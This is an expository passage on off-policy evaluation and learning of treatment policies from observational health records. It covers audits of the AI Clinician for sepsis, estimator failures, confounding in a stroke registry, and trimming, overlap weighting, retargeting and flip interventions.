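In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for these two treatments in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained the policy, which they called the AI Clinician, on MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. The policy recommends the same action for every patient in a state. It chooses from 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The only reward comes at the end of the record and is 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

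As a safeguard, the researchers first removed actions that clinicians had taken fewer than five times in a state. They then counted how often each remaining action in each state led to each possible next state, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward under those frequencies. They also built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its value.

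The researchers tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using self-normalised importance weights to estimate its value and death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale with a maximum of 100. A value of 84.5 would require more than nine in ten patients to survive, whereas about 84% of these patients did. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the policy's recommendations. The researchers concluded that the policy's choices were on average reliably better than the clinicians'.

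### An audit of the rarest recommendations

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states in which the recommended treatment was rare and more aggressive than usual care. One such state occurred 632 times in the training data. Patients in this state had mostly normal measurements and a slightly raised white cell count. Clinicians most often gave them no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended a vasopressor and 848 ml of fluid.

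Clinicians had chosen that combination 6 times, and all 6 patients survived. They had chosen the usual treatment 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The model therefore learned that the aggressive treatment led to better survival, 100% against 92%. Six survivors are very weak evidence for this. If the aggressive treatment made no difference, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). Even if it reduced survival to 80%, all six would survive about a quarter of the time.

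Confounding is a less likely explanation in this state. Doctors tend to give large doses to patients who look sicker than their records indicate, which would make aggressive treatment appear more dangerous than it is.

The pattern was common. Ji and colleagues took the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended action least often and compared that action with the one clinicians chose most often.

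| In these 100 states | Recommended action | Clinicians' most common action |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of clinicians' choices | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| Average observations per state | 6.4 | 154.5 |
| States where the action includes a vasopressor | 87 | 1 |

In 49 of the 87 states, the recommended vasopressor dose was in the upper half of all doses that clinicians gave. The 100 states accounted for 26.2% of the training data, so a hospital that followed the policy would often have received such recommendations.

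The rule against actions with fewer than five observations did not prevent this. An average of 6.4 observations is barely above the cutoff, and survival rates based on so few patients are still very noisy. Ji and colleagues say only that small samples may explain the high doses, but the counts do not depend on that explanation. They audited a replication on a somewhat different group of patients, not the original model.

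They also compared the model's predictions with individual patients' notes. One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. By twenty hours into her stay, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments, and she later went home in good condition. The policy would have restarted both at higher doses, although she had already shown signs of fluid in the lungs, which extra fluid can worsen. In two of five simulations of her stay under the policy, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor.

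This prediction points to a second flaw, which more data on rare actions would not correct. The developers had cut long records off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome to the last remaining step. A patient who was still very ill at that point therefore looked like one who had just left intensive care. The four-hour steps made this problem worse, because a patient could receive a vasopressor early in a step and be stable by the end. Among training records that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% in the simulations under the policy.

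### No treatment for the sickest patients

Two years earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had reported the opposite error using the same database. Three of the AI Clinician's five creators worked on it. Its policies, trained on data from 19,275 sepsis patients, tended to recommend minimal treatment for those with the worst organ failure. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, while data on untreated ones were missing. The algorithm therefore rated an option that doctors rarely or never tried above treatments with known poor results. The hypothetical log of severe patients has the same structure, except that nobody knows how the real patients would have fared without treatment.

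The AI Clinician overtreated stable patients in the audited states, while these policies undertreated critically ill ones. Clinicians rarely give stable patients large doses of a vasopressor or leave critically ill patients untreated, so a preference for actions with little data can explain both errors.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary modelling choices. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the patients' measurements into 100 states, then repeated the grouping four times from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only about 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. A doctor could not rely on advice that changes this much with a random starting point, although some of the disagreements may be between doses that work equally well.

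### Evaluation methods that disagree

Gottesman and colleagues then asked whether standard off-policy evaluation would reveal such problems. They used 750 states, split the data into training and test sets 50 times, and estimated the learned policy's value by several methods. Survival earned 100 points and death −100, discounted by 5% per four-hour step. For a typical stay of 13 steps, the clinicians' 21% mortality gives a value of about 30, and zero mortality would give about 50.

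An outcome model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would be possible only if nobody died and stays became much shorter. Plain reweighting and the plain doubly robust estimator gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Self-normalised versions gave believable values but ranked the policies differently. The self-normalised doubly robust estimator ranked the learned policy above the clinicians, though its estimate included some of the outcome model's upward bias. Without the outcome model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy.

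The never-treat policy scored well because only patients who received neither treatment kept any weight, and they were healthier to begin with. The log contained too few untreated sick patients for reweighting to correct this, and self-normalisation hid this shortage.

Of 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The effective sample size, calculated from the squared weights, can be no larger than that. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients throughout their stays, so the poor overlap came partly from the length of the sequences and not only from unusual recommendations.

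Another popular check plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the policy seems to be right. The evidence for the AI Clinician included such plots. Gottesman and colleagues drew them for their learned policy, random treatment and no treatment. All three produced the same U-shaped curve, and the vasopressor curves were indistinguishable. Almost any policy will appear to do well on this check, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are close to zero on the scale of the plot. Low mortality among patients who received the recommended dose is therefore weak evidence for a policy.

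### The critique of the AI Clinician and the reply

In the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the model or its evaluation was flawed. They argued that importance weights let a policy avoid being scored on the hardest cases by recommending different treatments from the doctors. Liu and colleagues later described the same problem as propensity overfitting.

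Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour steps. Its estimated value was higher than the clinicians'. But for one patient, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period, even though the patient's blood pressure was below the usual minimum target.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this experiment used different patients and a different model, so it could not show how the AI Clinician behaved. They objected to drawing conclusions from a single hand-picked patient. They explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, since it discards everyone who received a drug. They argued that the same bias did not favor the AI Clinician, because it recommended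 vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They described the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for clinical use.

The objection to the replication is fair. But the explanation of the no-drug result implies that reweighting can score different policies on different kinds of patient. This could also have happened with the AI Clinician, despite the higher vasopressor use, because the patients who happened to receive its recommended doses may still have been healthier than the rest.

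In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also reported that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They offered this as evidence that the policy avoids decisions doctors almost never make. In the other 237 states the share was 5% or less, which is compatible with the 100 poorly supported states in the later audit.

As a further check, they simulated patients under the clinicians' own policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost the same as the real 22.5%, and the average length of stay also matched. But because clinicians rarely chose the actions in question, the simulation hardly tests the model's predictions for those actions. Ji and colleagues later found that the model was inaccurate even for ordinary care. It produced too many short stays, which the average length of stay did not show.

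Intensive-care records may also contain little information about the effects of different doses, even common ones. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Adding the doses that patients received barely improved the predictions. A separate model could not predict the doses well, so similar patients did receive different ones. The researchers suggest that this variation was too small to affect outcomes measurably, although they acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the dose information. If they are right, a policy trained on such data would learn little from common doses, and chance results for rare ones could more easily determine its choices.

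### Overlap and confounding in a stroke registry

Missing overlap is often hard to separate from confounding in the sepsis studies. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports enough diagnostics to tell them apart in a Korean stroke registry. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients at 20 hospitals, admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policies chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6. The main learning method, conservative Q-learning, lowers its value estimates for actions outside the log.

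Despite this precaution, overlap was extremely poor. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee attributes this mainly to the option of prescribing anticoagulants without a statin. Doctors chose this option for 2.5% of patients, but the policy recommended it much more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

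Two decisions that each had a propensity equal to the average prescribing rate of 2.5% would give a weight of 1/0.025² = 1,600. A weight near 10¹⁵ from two decisions requires propensities of about 3 in 100 million each. A registry of this size cannot measure probabilities that small, so the propensity model must have extrapolated them.

Because the weights were unusable, Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates action values for one fixed policy. Where Q-learning takes the highest value among the next actions, fitted Q-evaluation uses the actions that the policy under evaluation would take:

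target = r + γ Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′).

The analyst fits a model to these targets, uses it to calculate new targets, and repeats. To estimate the policy's value, the analyst averages the final model's values for the actions the policy would choose in the patients' starting states. The method needs no importance weights and does not search for the highest estimate at every step.

It still cannot supply missing evidence. Suppose an analyst uses it for the hypothetical patients whose doctors could operate or wait. For a policy that waits and then treats severe patients, it gives the correct survival rate of 60%, where Q-learning gave 75%. For a policy that waits and then withholds treatment, the true rate is 30%, but it still gives 75% because the only evidence comes from the same four untreated patients. With a neural network or another approximate model, the answer also depends on whether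 the model can represent the true values, and Rhee could not rule out that this assumption was violated.

A common shortcut is to read a policy's value directly from the action values that its learning algorithm produced. Across about 450 training runs, these direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The exact ratios may be misleading, because fitted Q-evaluation can also be wrong and a ratio can become very large when the smaller estimate is close to zero. But higher direct estimates are what we would expect if the learning algorithm overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions.

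Fitted Q-evaluation also showed an apparent improvement over the doctors, but most of it disappeared when Rhee removed the part of the outcome predictable from patients' initial condition. Rhee did this by training a model to predict disability from 743 facts about each patient, excluding treatment, and subtracting its prediction from the reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
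|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, mainly disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard reward with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability adjusted for initial condition | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and early worsening both adjusted | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

On this scale, one point of disability equals 0.167, so even the largest gain was about 0.06 points. A similar analysis of disability after one year gave a gain of 0.0133 before adjustment and −0.0004 after adjustment.

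The disappearance of the gain is evidence of what Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding. Sicker patients receive different treatment and also have worse outcomes, so a value model can attribute the effect of severity to treatment. With a perfect value model, subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's initial condition would lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave the gain unchanged. The change in the gain therefore suggests that the fitted model had not fully adjusted for severity, even though the registry recorded it.

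The small effective sample size and the huge weights are overlap failures. They depend on what the policy recommends and what doctors prescribed, not on how the reward scores the outcomes. With the reward adjusted to remove the confounding, the newly learned policy still had poor overlap, with an effective sample size of 2.5%, well below the 10% that Rhee treats as a minimum.

A separate analysis of statins helps show how much each problem mattered. About 90% of patients received a statin, so few untreated patients were available for comparison. Rhee used separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients and estimated an average benefit of 0.0355, which fell to 0.0088 after adjusting the outcome for initial condition. Among the 9,900 patients whose propensity of receiving a statin was between 0.1 and 0.9, the adjusted estimate was 0.0029. Most of the reduction came from adjusting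 for severity, and the rest came from restricting the comparison to patients with better overlap. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee puts this at no more than 27%, far too little to explain the whole change.

### A decision on which clinicians differ

Developers can reduce the overlap problem by choosing a narrower question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) considered patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, the policy decided only whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin but give little detail on when to start it. Earlier randomised trials of the drug had not found a significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study.

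In three external databases with 10,217 patients, clinicians started vasopressin in 31% of patients, ranging from 20% in one database to nearly half in another. Both starting the drug and not starting it were common overall, unlike large vasopressor doses in the AI Clinician's rarest states. The policy, trained on 3,608 patients in California, would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, usually earlier than clinicians did and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Patients whose hourly treatment matched the policy's recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

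There is less overlap when timing is taken into account. The policy recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors eventually started it, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the recommended hour. An average rate of 31% also does not guarantee enough examples among the less severely ill patients whom the policy would treat but doctors usually would not.

The estimated benefit is uncertain in other ways. Among the California hospital patients kept out of training, the reweighted difference in reward was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight. Unrecorded differences between patients could explain the association with mortality if they were linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46.

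Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, cautioned in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. Such a trial should be easier to justify than a trial of the AI Clinician's rarest recommendations, because doctors already routinely make both of the choices it would compare.

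## Trimming and overlap weighting: learning from the cases where people differed

The vasopressin study reduced its overlap problem by choosing a question on which clinicians already disagreed. Trimming and overlap weighting also focus the analysis on cases where decisions differed, but they do so by formula. Trimming drops cases whose propensities are too close to 0 or 1. Overlap weighting keeps every case but gives less weight to those where the human decision was more predictable. Both methods make estimates more precise, but they change the target population, the group of cases over which the analyst computes an average effect or a policy value.

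Statisticians developed both methods to estimate average treatment effects, the average of Y(1) − Y(0), and researchers later adapted them to learning policies.

### Why dropping cases can reduce variance

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out when an analyst should discard data. Suppose outcomes are equally noisy for all patients under both actions, with variance σ², and e(x) is the propensity of treatment. The variance of the estimated average effect over n cases is then roughly

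σ² × Σᵢ k(Xᵢ) / n², where k(x) = 1 / [e(x)(1 − e(x))].

The term k(x) equals 4 when doctors treat half of the patients of kind x, and it grows without limit as the propensity approaches 0 or 1. Dropping a case reduces n, which raises the variance, but it also removes that case's k(x) from the sum.

To see which effect is larger, suppose an analyst has n cases whose terms add up to S and considers adding one more. The variance changes from σ²S/n² to σ²(S + k)/(n + 1)². When n is large, this is an improvement only if k is less than about 2S/n, or twice the average among the cases already included. Crump and colleagues prove a general version. If no case exceeds twice the overall average, the analyst should keep them all. Otherwise the best subset contains the cases with α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α, and the cutoff α solves

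1/[α(1 − α)] = 2 × E[ k(X) | k(X) ≤ 1/[α(1 − α)] ].

The formula uses only propensities, so an analyst can fix the sample before looking at any outcomes. This removes the temptation to choose a cutoff that gives a favorable result.

In the running example, k is 4 for mild patients and about 101 for severe ones. The variance is 0.043σ² over all 1,000 patients and 0.0067σ² over the 600 mild ones, so discarding the 400 severe patients reduces it to less than a sixth of its original value. Keeping the severe patients would reduce the variance only if doctors treated fewer than about 89.5% of them.

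That threshold is close to the rule of thumb the paper is best known for, keeping cases with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. Crump and colleagues compared this rule with the optimal cutoff for a range of propensity distributions. The variance under the rule was never more than 1.04 times the optimum, while trimming at the optimal cutoff reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten. A cutoff of 0.01 sometimes did much worse.

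### What trimming gives up

The 0.1 to 0.9 rule removes all 400 severe patients from the example. If treatment makes no difference to mild patients but raises the survival of severe ones from 30% to 60%, the average effect over everyone is 12 percentage points. The trimmed estimate would be close to zero, which is correct for mild patients but would badly mislead a reader who applied it to all patients. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting the effect for the remaining group alongside the less precise estimate for everyone, and they do not claim that the remaining group is of special interest.

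In their own application, trimming removed most of the data. They used a well-known job-training dataset that combines 185 trainees with 2,490 people from a national household survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned $1,530 on average and the survey group $19,060, so few people in the survey resembled a trainee. Trimming at the optimal cutoff of 0.066 left 312 of the 2,675 people. They calculated that this reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000, which mainly shows that the data could never have measured the effect for the whole group. The estimated effect changed sign from one target population to another, although the standard errors were large.

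Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, point out that a cutoff of 0.1 removed about 90% of that sample. They also show that results can depend heavily on the cutoff. In American survey data from 2009, they estimated the gap in medical spending between White and Hispanic adults with similar health and demographic characteristics:

| Propensities kept | Estimated gap |
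|---|---|
| All | $699 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | $611 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | $1,326 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | $1,171 |

The true gap may differ between these groups, so the estimates don't necessarily contradict one another. But an analyst who reports only one of them hides a choice that can double the estimate.

A fixed cutoff can increase the variance. Li and colleagues simulated a comparison in which one group was 20 times the size of the other. Most propensities were close to 0 or 1, so the 0.1 to 0.9 rule discarded many useful cases. With this rule, the variance was 3.31 times that of a simple difference in means, compared with 2.48 times for ordinary reweighting without trimming. The same problem can arise in logs where one action is uncommon for everybody, because the best cutoff is then well below 0.1.

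The remaining group can also be hard to describe. In the running example, it is the mild patients. In a study with dozens of features, it is everyone whose propensity a statistical model puts between 0.1 and 0.9, and doctors have no everyday name for such patients. Crump and colleagues reply that anyone who has a person's recorded features can check whether that person belongs. But adding features usually makes decisions more predictable, as D'Amour and colleagues explained, so the same patient may be inside the range under one model and outside it under another.

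### Balancing weights

Li and colleagues describe trimming as one member of a large family of weighting methods. The analyst chooses a function h(x) that states how much each kind of case should count in the target population. Treated and untreated cases then receive the weights

w₁(x) = h(x)/e(x) and w₀(x) = h(x)/(1 − e(x)).

Of the cases of kind x in the log, a fraction e(x) were treated and a fraction 1 − e(x) were not. Multiplying by the weights cancels these factors, so both groups have the same mix of cases, whatever h is. This is why Li and colleagues call the weights balancing weights. The last column of the table gives the share of severe patients in the running example's target population.

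| Target population | h(x) | Treated weight | Untreated weight | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | 40% |
| Treated patients | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) | 57% |
| Untreated patients | 1 − e | (1 − e)/e | 1 | 1.3% |
| Trimmed at 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | 1/e or 0 | 1/(1 − e) or 0 | 0% |
| Overlap | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e | 2.6% |

Overlap weights are the choice of h that minimises the variance when outcomes are equally noisy. For a general h, the variance of the estimated effect in a large log of n cases is

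(σ²/n) × E[ h(X)² / (e(X)(1 − e(X))) ] / (E[h(X)])².

To find the minimum, write h as the product of h/√(e(1 − e)) and √(e(1 − e)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

(E[h])² ≤ E[ h² / (e(1 − e)) ] × E[ e(1 − e) ].

The variance is therefore at least (σ²/n) / E[e(1 − e)], with equality exactly when h is proportional to e(1 − e), because the two factors in the product are then proportional to each other. Crump and colleagues had already derived the same weights, though they treated them mainly as a statistical device.

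Overlap weighting weights each case by its probability of receiving the other action. Each of the 396 treated severe patients has a weight of 0.01, and each of the four untreated ones has a weight of 0.99, so the severe patients' weights total 3.96 in each group. Mild patients have a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 150 in each group. Severe patients therefore account for 3.96/153.96, or 2.6%, of the weight. The 304 untreated patients have an effective sample size of about 24 with ordinary reweighting and about 300 with overlap weights, because no untreated patient then counts more than twice as much as another.

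Overlap weighting improves only slightly on trimming here, with a variance of 0.0065σ² compared with 0.0067σ² for the mild patients alone. In larger problems with propensities of every size, overlap weighting has the advantage of needing no cutoff.

Overlap weights have another useful property when the analyst estimates propensities with logistic regression. The weighted average of every feature in the regression is then exactly the same in the treated and untreated groups, even in a small sample. The proof is short. Let Zᵢ be 1 for treated cases and 0 for others, and let êᵢ be the estimated propensity. For each feature x, including the constant term, fitting the regression by maximum likelihood makes Σᵢ xᵢ(Zᵢ − êᵢ) equal to zero. But

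Σᵢ xᵢZᵢ(1 − êᵢ) − Σᵢ xᵢ(1 − Zᵢ)êᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ(Zᵢ − êᵢ),

so the weighted totals on the two sides must match. The guarantee covers only averages of features in the regression. If the effect of age depends on blood pressure, for example, the analyst should also include their product.

Li and colleagues tested overlap weighting on 5,735 hospital patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter placed in the heart to measure its function. After adjusting for 72 features, overlap weighting estimated that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 6.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. Ordinary reweighting estimated a drop of 5.9 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The two methods differed more in a comparison of medical spending by White and Asian adults. Under ordinary reweighting, one Asian woman with a body mass index of 55.4 received 33% of the total weight given to the 1,446 Asian respondents.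 The largest overlap weight was 0.09% of the total.

### Patients on whom doctors disagree

Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is often the one that matters. It consists mainly of patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. Doctors may disagree about how to treat these patients, which medical researchers call equipoise, and new evidence could change the care they receive. There is little need to study what happens when doctors give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it or withhold it from patients who aren't.

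This argument assumes that doctors agree for good reasons. When they agree because of a guideline, an insurer's rule or a habit, the excluded patients may be the ones for whom a different decision would help most. Well-founded agreement and a shared mistake can produce the same propensities. The weights are also a problem if the policy will treat everyone, because they reflect how much we can learn about a patient from the log, regardless of how much a wrong decision would harm that patient. In the example, severe patients have only 2.6% of the weight, although a wrong decision lowers their chance of survival by 30 percentage points.

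### Choosing a method when overlap fails

Several other weights resemble overlap weights, and *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares them under violations of overlap. Matching weights use the smaller of e and 1 − e, and entropy weights use a measure of how uncertain the decision was. In the running example, severe patients would receive 1.3% of the total weight under matching weights and about 5% under entropy weights. Beta weights raise e and 1 − e to powers that the analyst chooses. High powers concentrate nearly all the weight on propensities around one half. In the tutorial's simulations, this concentration made results more sensitive to errors in the propensity model, because fewer patients determined the answer.

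The tutorial's advice depends on whether the violation is practical or structural. If it is practical, the log may still support an imprecise estimate for everyone, and capping extreme weights can be a reasonable compromise. If it is structural, the analyst has to choose another target population. Overlap weights change the target population automatically, but patients for whom the alternative was impossible usually keep a small weight, because estimated propensities are rarely exactly 0 or 1.

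In the running example, capping keeps the original target population only for the treated patients, although the tutorial describes it as a way to keep that population. With the earlier cap of 10, severe patients keep their 40% share of the treated group but not of the untreated group, so part of any difference in survival would reflect severity. Trimming and overlap weighting avoid this because they apply the same h to both groups.

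The tutorial covers a newer type of estimate that has the same difficulty. It leaves the treated patients as they are and applies overlap weights only to the comparison group, which avoids large weights when estimating how treatment affected those who received it. But in the example, it would compare a treated group that is 57% severe with an untreated group that is 5% severe. The estimate is safer when few treated patients lack a similar untreated patient.

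### Training a policy on reweighted cases

A change of target population can alter an average effect completely, as the example shows, but it need not alter the best policy. If treatment is better for severe patients, this remains true whether they make up 40% or 2.6% of the cases. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, uses this fact to train policies on a population that is easier to learn from. He replaces the usual policy value with a weighted one,

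V(π; w) = E[ w(X) Σₐ π(a|X) m(X, a) ],

where m is again the true average outcome, and the developer searches for the policy with the highest weighted value.

Kallus proves that if every weight is above zero and the policies being compared include one that picks the best action for every kind of case, the weights don't affect which policies are best. That policy has the highest possible outcome within each kind of case, so it has the highest weighted average. Any policy that ties with it must choose a best action in practically every case. Trimming breaks the first condition by giving severe patients zero weight, so a policy that is best for mild patients gets the top score whatever it does with severe ones.

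Since many weights lead to the same best policy, Kallus chooses those that make policy values easiest to estimate. For two actions and equal noise, they turn out to be the overlap weights. With K actions, they are

w(x) ∝ 1 / [ Σₐ 1/μ(a|x) + K/2 − 1 ],

which is again e(1 − e) when K = 2. A single rare option is enough to reduce a case's weight. With three options and propensities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, a case counts about one-eleventh as much as one whose options are equally common, even though the log may be very informative about the choice between the first two. In problems like the sepsis studies, with 25 combinations of doses, most patients probably have at least one very rare option. Removing such options from the policy's choices before computing the weights would seem sensible.

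Retargeting does not help if the policy can make a separate decision for each kind of case. In the running example, a policy might have one setting for mild patients and another for severe ones. Overlap weights multiply all the terms for severe patients by the same small number, so the four untreated patients still determine the recommendation for that group. Retargeting helps when a policy applies one rule to many kinds of case, because noise from poorly supported cases can then distort the decisions for the others.

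The simplest such rule is a choice between treating everyone and treating no one. The table shows two hypothetical logs with the same propensities as the running example. Effects are the gain in survival from treatment, in percentage points.

| Log | Mild patients | Severe patients | Average over everyone | Overlap-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −15 | −4.8 | +1.6 |
| Second | −2 | +30 | +10.8 | −1.2 |

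In the first log, the −15 comes from the four untreated severe patients, and the true effect is +30, so treating everyone is best for both groups. Ordinary training would lead to treating no one, while retargeting would correctly lead to treating everyone. In the second log, a larger sample shows the severe patients' benefit correctly, but treatment slightly harms mild patients. The best policy would treat only the severe patients, but the only options are to treat everyone or no one. Treating everyone is 10.8 points better, but retargeting would lead to treating no one.

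Kallus's simulations show both patterns. He generated cases with two features, two actions and poor overlap, and trained policies that had to separate the cases with a straight line. He measured regret, the average outcome lost compared with the best action for each case, over 5,000 repetitions at each of 20 sample sizes. When the best policy was a straight line, retargeting reduced regret by a factor of about ten. When the true boundary was curved, retargeting still helped at moderate sample sizes, but in very large samples its regret stopped falling and ordinary doubly robust learning did slightly better. By then there was little noise left to remove, and the bias from fitting the wrong population remained.

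He also tested the method on data from a French experiment in which 43,977 unemployed people were randomly offered standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from a private one. In each of 1,440 repetitions, he set aside a fifth of the people for training and divided them into three groups by their characteristics. Within each group, he removed about seven-eighths of the records for two of the programmes and about a quarter of those for the third. He scored the policies on the other four-fifths of the people, whose assignment was random with known probabilities. He subtracted each programme's average result from its outcomes, so a policy that offers everyone the same programme scores about zero.

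| Learning method | Ordinary training | Retargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Doubly robust | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| Importance weights | 2.09 | 2.65 |

The standard errors were at most 0.006. Retargeting improved the doubly robust result by 70% and the result from importance weights by 27%. It did not help the outcome model, which did worse than offering everyone the same programme. Kallus suggests that the model fitted the data badly, and reweighting the cases after it has made its predictions cannot correct them. The overlap problems in this test were also fairly mild, since the thinned data still contained people from every programme in each group.

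Kallus considers retargeting generally safe. Developers usually apply a policy to a somewhat different population from the one in the log, so he sees little reason to keep the original mix of cases. This is reasonable when the difference between the two populations is unknown. But retargeting shifts the mix in a known direction, away from cases on which people agreed, such as severe patients, whom a hospital will continue to admit. His guarantee for the original population holds only if the policy class contains an optimal policy. Even then, he can guarantee only that regret is at most the regret on the reweighted cases times the largest ratio of a case's original weight to its new weight, which is about 16 in the running example. He notes that this bound is too loose to explain the gains in his experiments, and a general theory of those gains is still missing.

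### The need for a default

A trained policy returns an action for every case it receives, even cases that had almost no influence on its training. If developers trim the severe patients and then fit a policy that uses age and blood pressure, the policy will still recommend an action for the next severe patient by extrapolating from mild patients. If treatment slightly harms mild patients, the policy may learn to treat no one, including severe patients. It would then be making the same unsupported recommendation as before, without even the four untreated patients as evidence.

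The danger is easy to miss because the usual checks improve. The effective sample size rises, the confidence interval narrows, and no propensity in the trimmed data is extreme. But these figures describe only the training population, so they can't show how the policy will perform on patients outside it.

Developers therefore need to specify what happens to a case outside the range. The system could make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor, or it could recommend the usual treatment. Leaving the decision to doctors has a statistical advantage. If they continue to decide as they did in the log, every severe patient has an importance weight of one, and the estimated survival rate for these patients is the 60% observed in the log. The hospital can then evaluate, without large weights, the whole arrangement in which the policy decides for mild patients and doctors decide for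 severe ones.

### Flip interventions and sequences of decisions

Overlap weighting already implies a default of this kind. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (McClean, Levis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weighted average effect compares two policies that a hospital could actually carry out. Let f(x) be a weight between 0 and 1. The first policy still treats patients who would have been treated anyway, and switches each of the others to treatment with probability f(x). The second policy leaves untreated patients alone and switches each treated patient to no treatment with the same probability. The weighted average effect is the difference in average outcomes between the two policies, divided by the difference in the share of patients treated.

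With overlap weights in the running example, f is 0.25 for mild patients and 0.0099 for severe ones. The first policy would start treatment for about 75 of the 300 untreated mild patients and practically none of the four untreated severe ones. The second would stop treatment for about 75 of the 300 treated mild patients and 4 of the 396 treated severe ones. Severe patients therefore make up 4 of the 154 people whose treatment differs between the policies, or 2.6%, the same share as before. The estimate describes a change in care for patients on whom doctors were divided, while almost everyone else keeps their usual treatment.

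This view makes it possible to extend weighting to sequences of decisions. Ordinary trimming uses facts known at the start, so it cannot handle a patient whose later condition leaves doctors with only one realistic option. A flip intervention instead applies the rule at every step, using the patient's history so far. If p is the propensity of the target action at some step, the new probability of that action is

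Q = p + f × (1 − p).

McClean and colleagues prove that the results of such a policy are identifiable from a log without unrecorded confounding under any violation of overlap, provided that f is zero wherever p is zero. Overlap weights, f = p(1 − p), meet this condition and keep the importance weights small. A step at which doctors took the target action has a weight of Q/p = 1 + (1 − p)², which is never more than 2. A record with three consecutive target actions, each with a propensity of 1%, has a weight of about 7.8, compared with one million under a policy that always takes the target action.

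However, the flip intervention hardly changes those steps. It raises the probability of the rare action from 1% to about 2%, so analysts can learn little from it about a policy that always takes that action. They can choose an f that intervenes more strongly, but this makes the weights larger. In a study of trade-union membership and pay, McClean and colleagues used f = 1 − exp(−20p). With this f, a worker with a 10% propensity to be in a union switches with a probability of 86%, and one with a 1% propensity switches with a probability of 18%.

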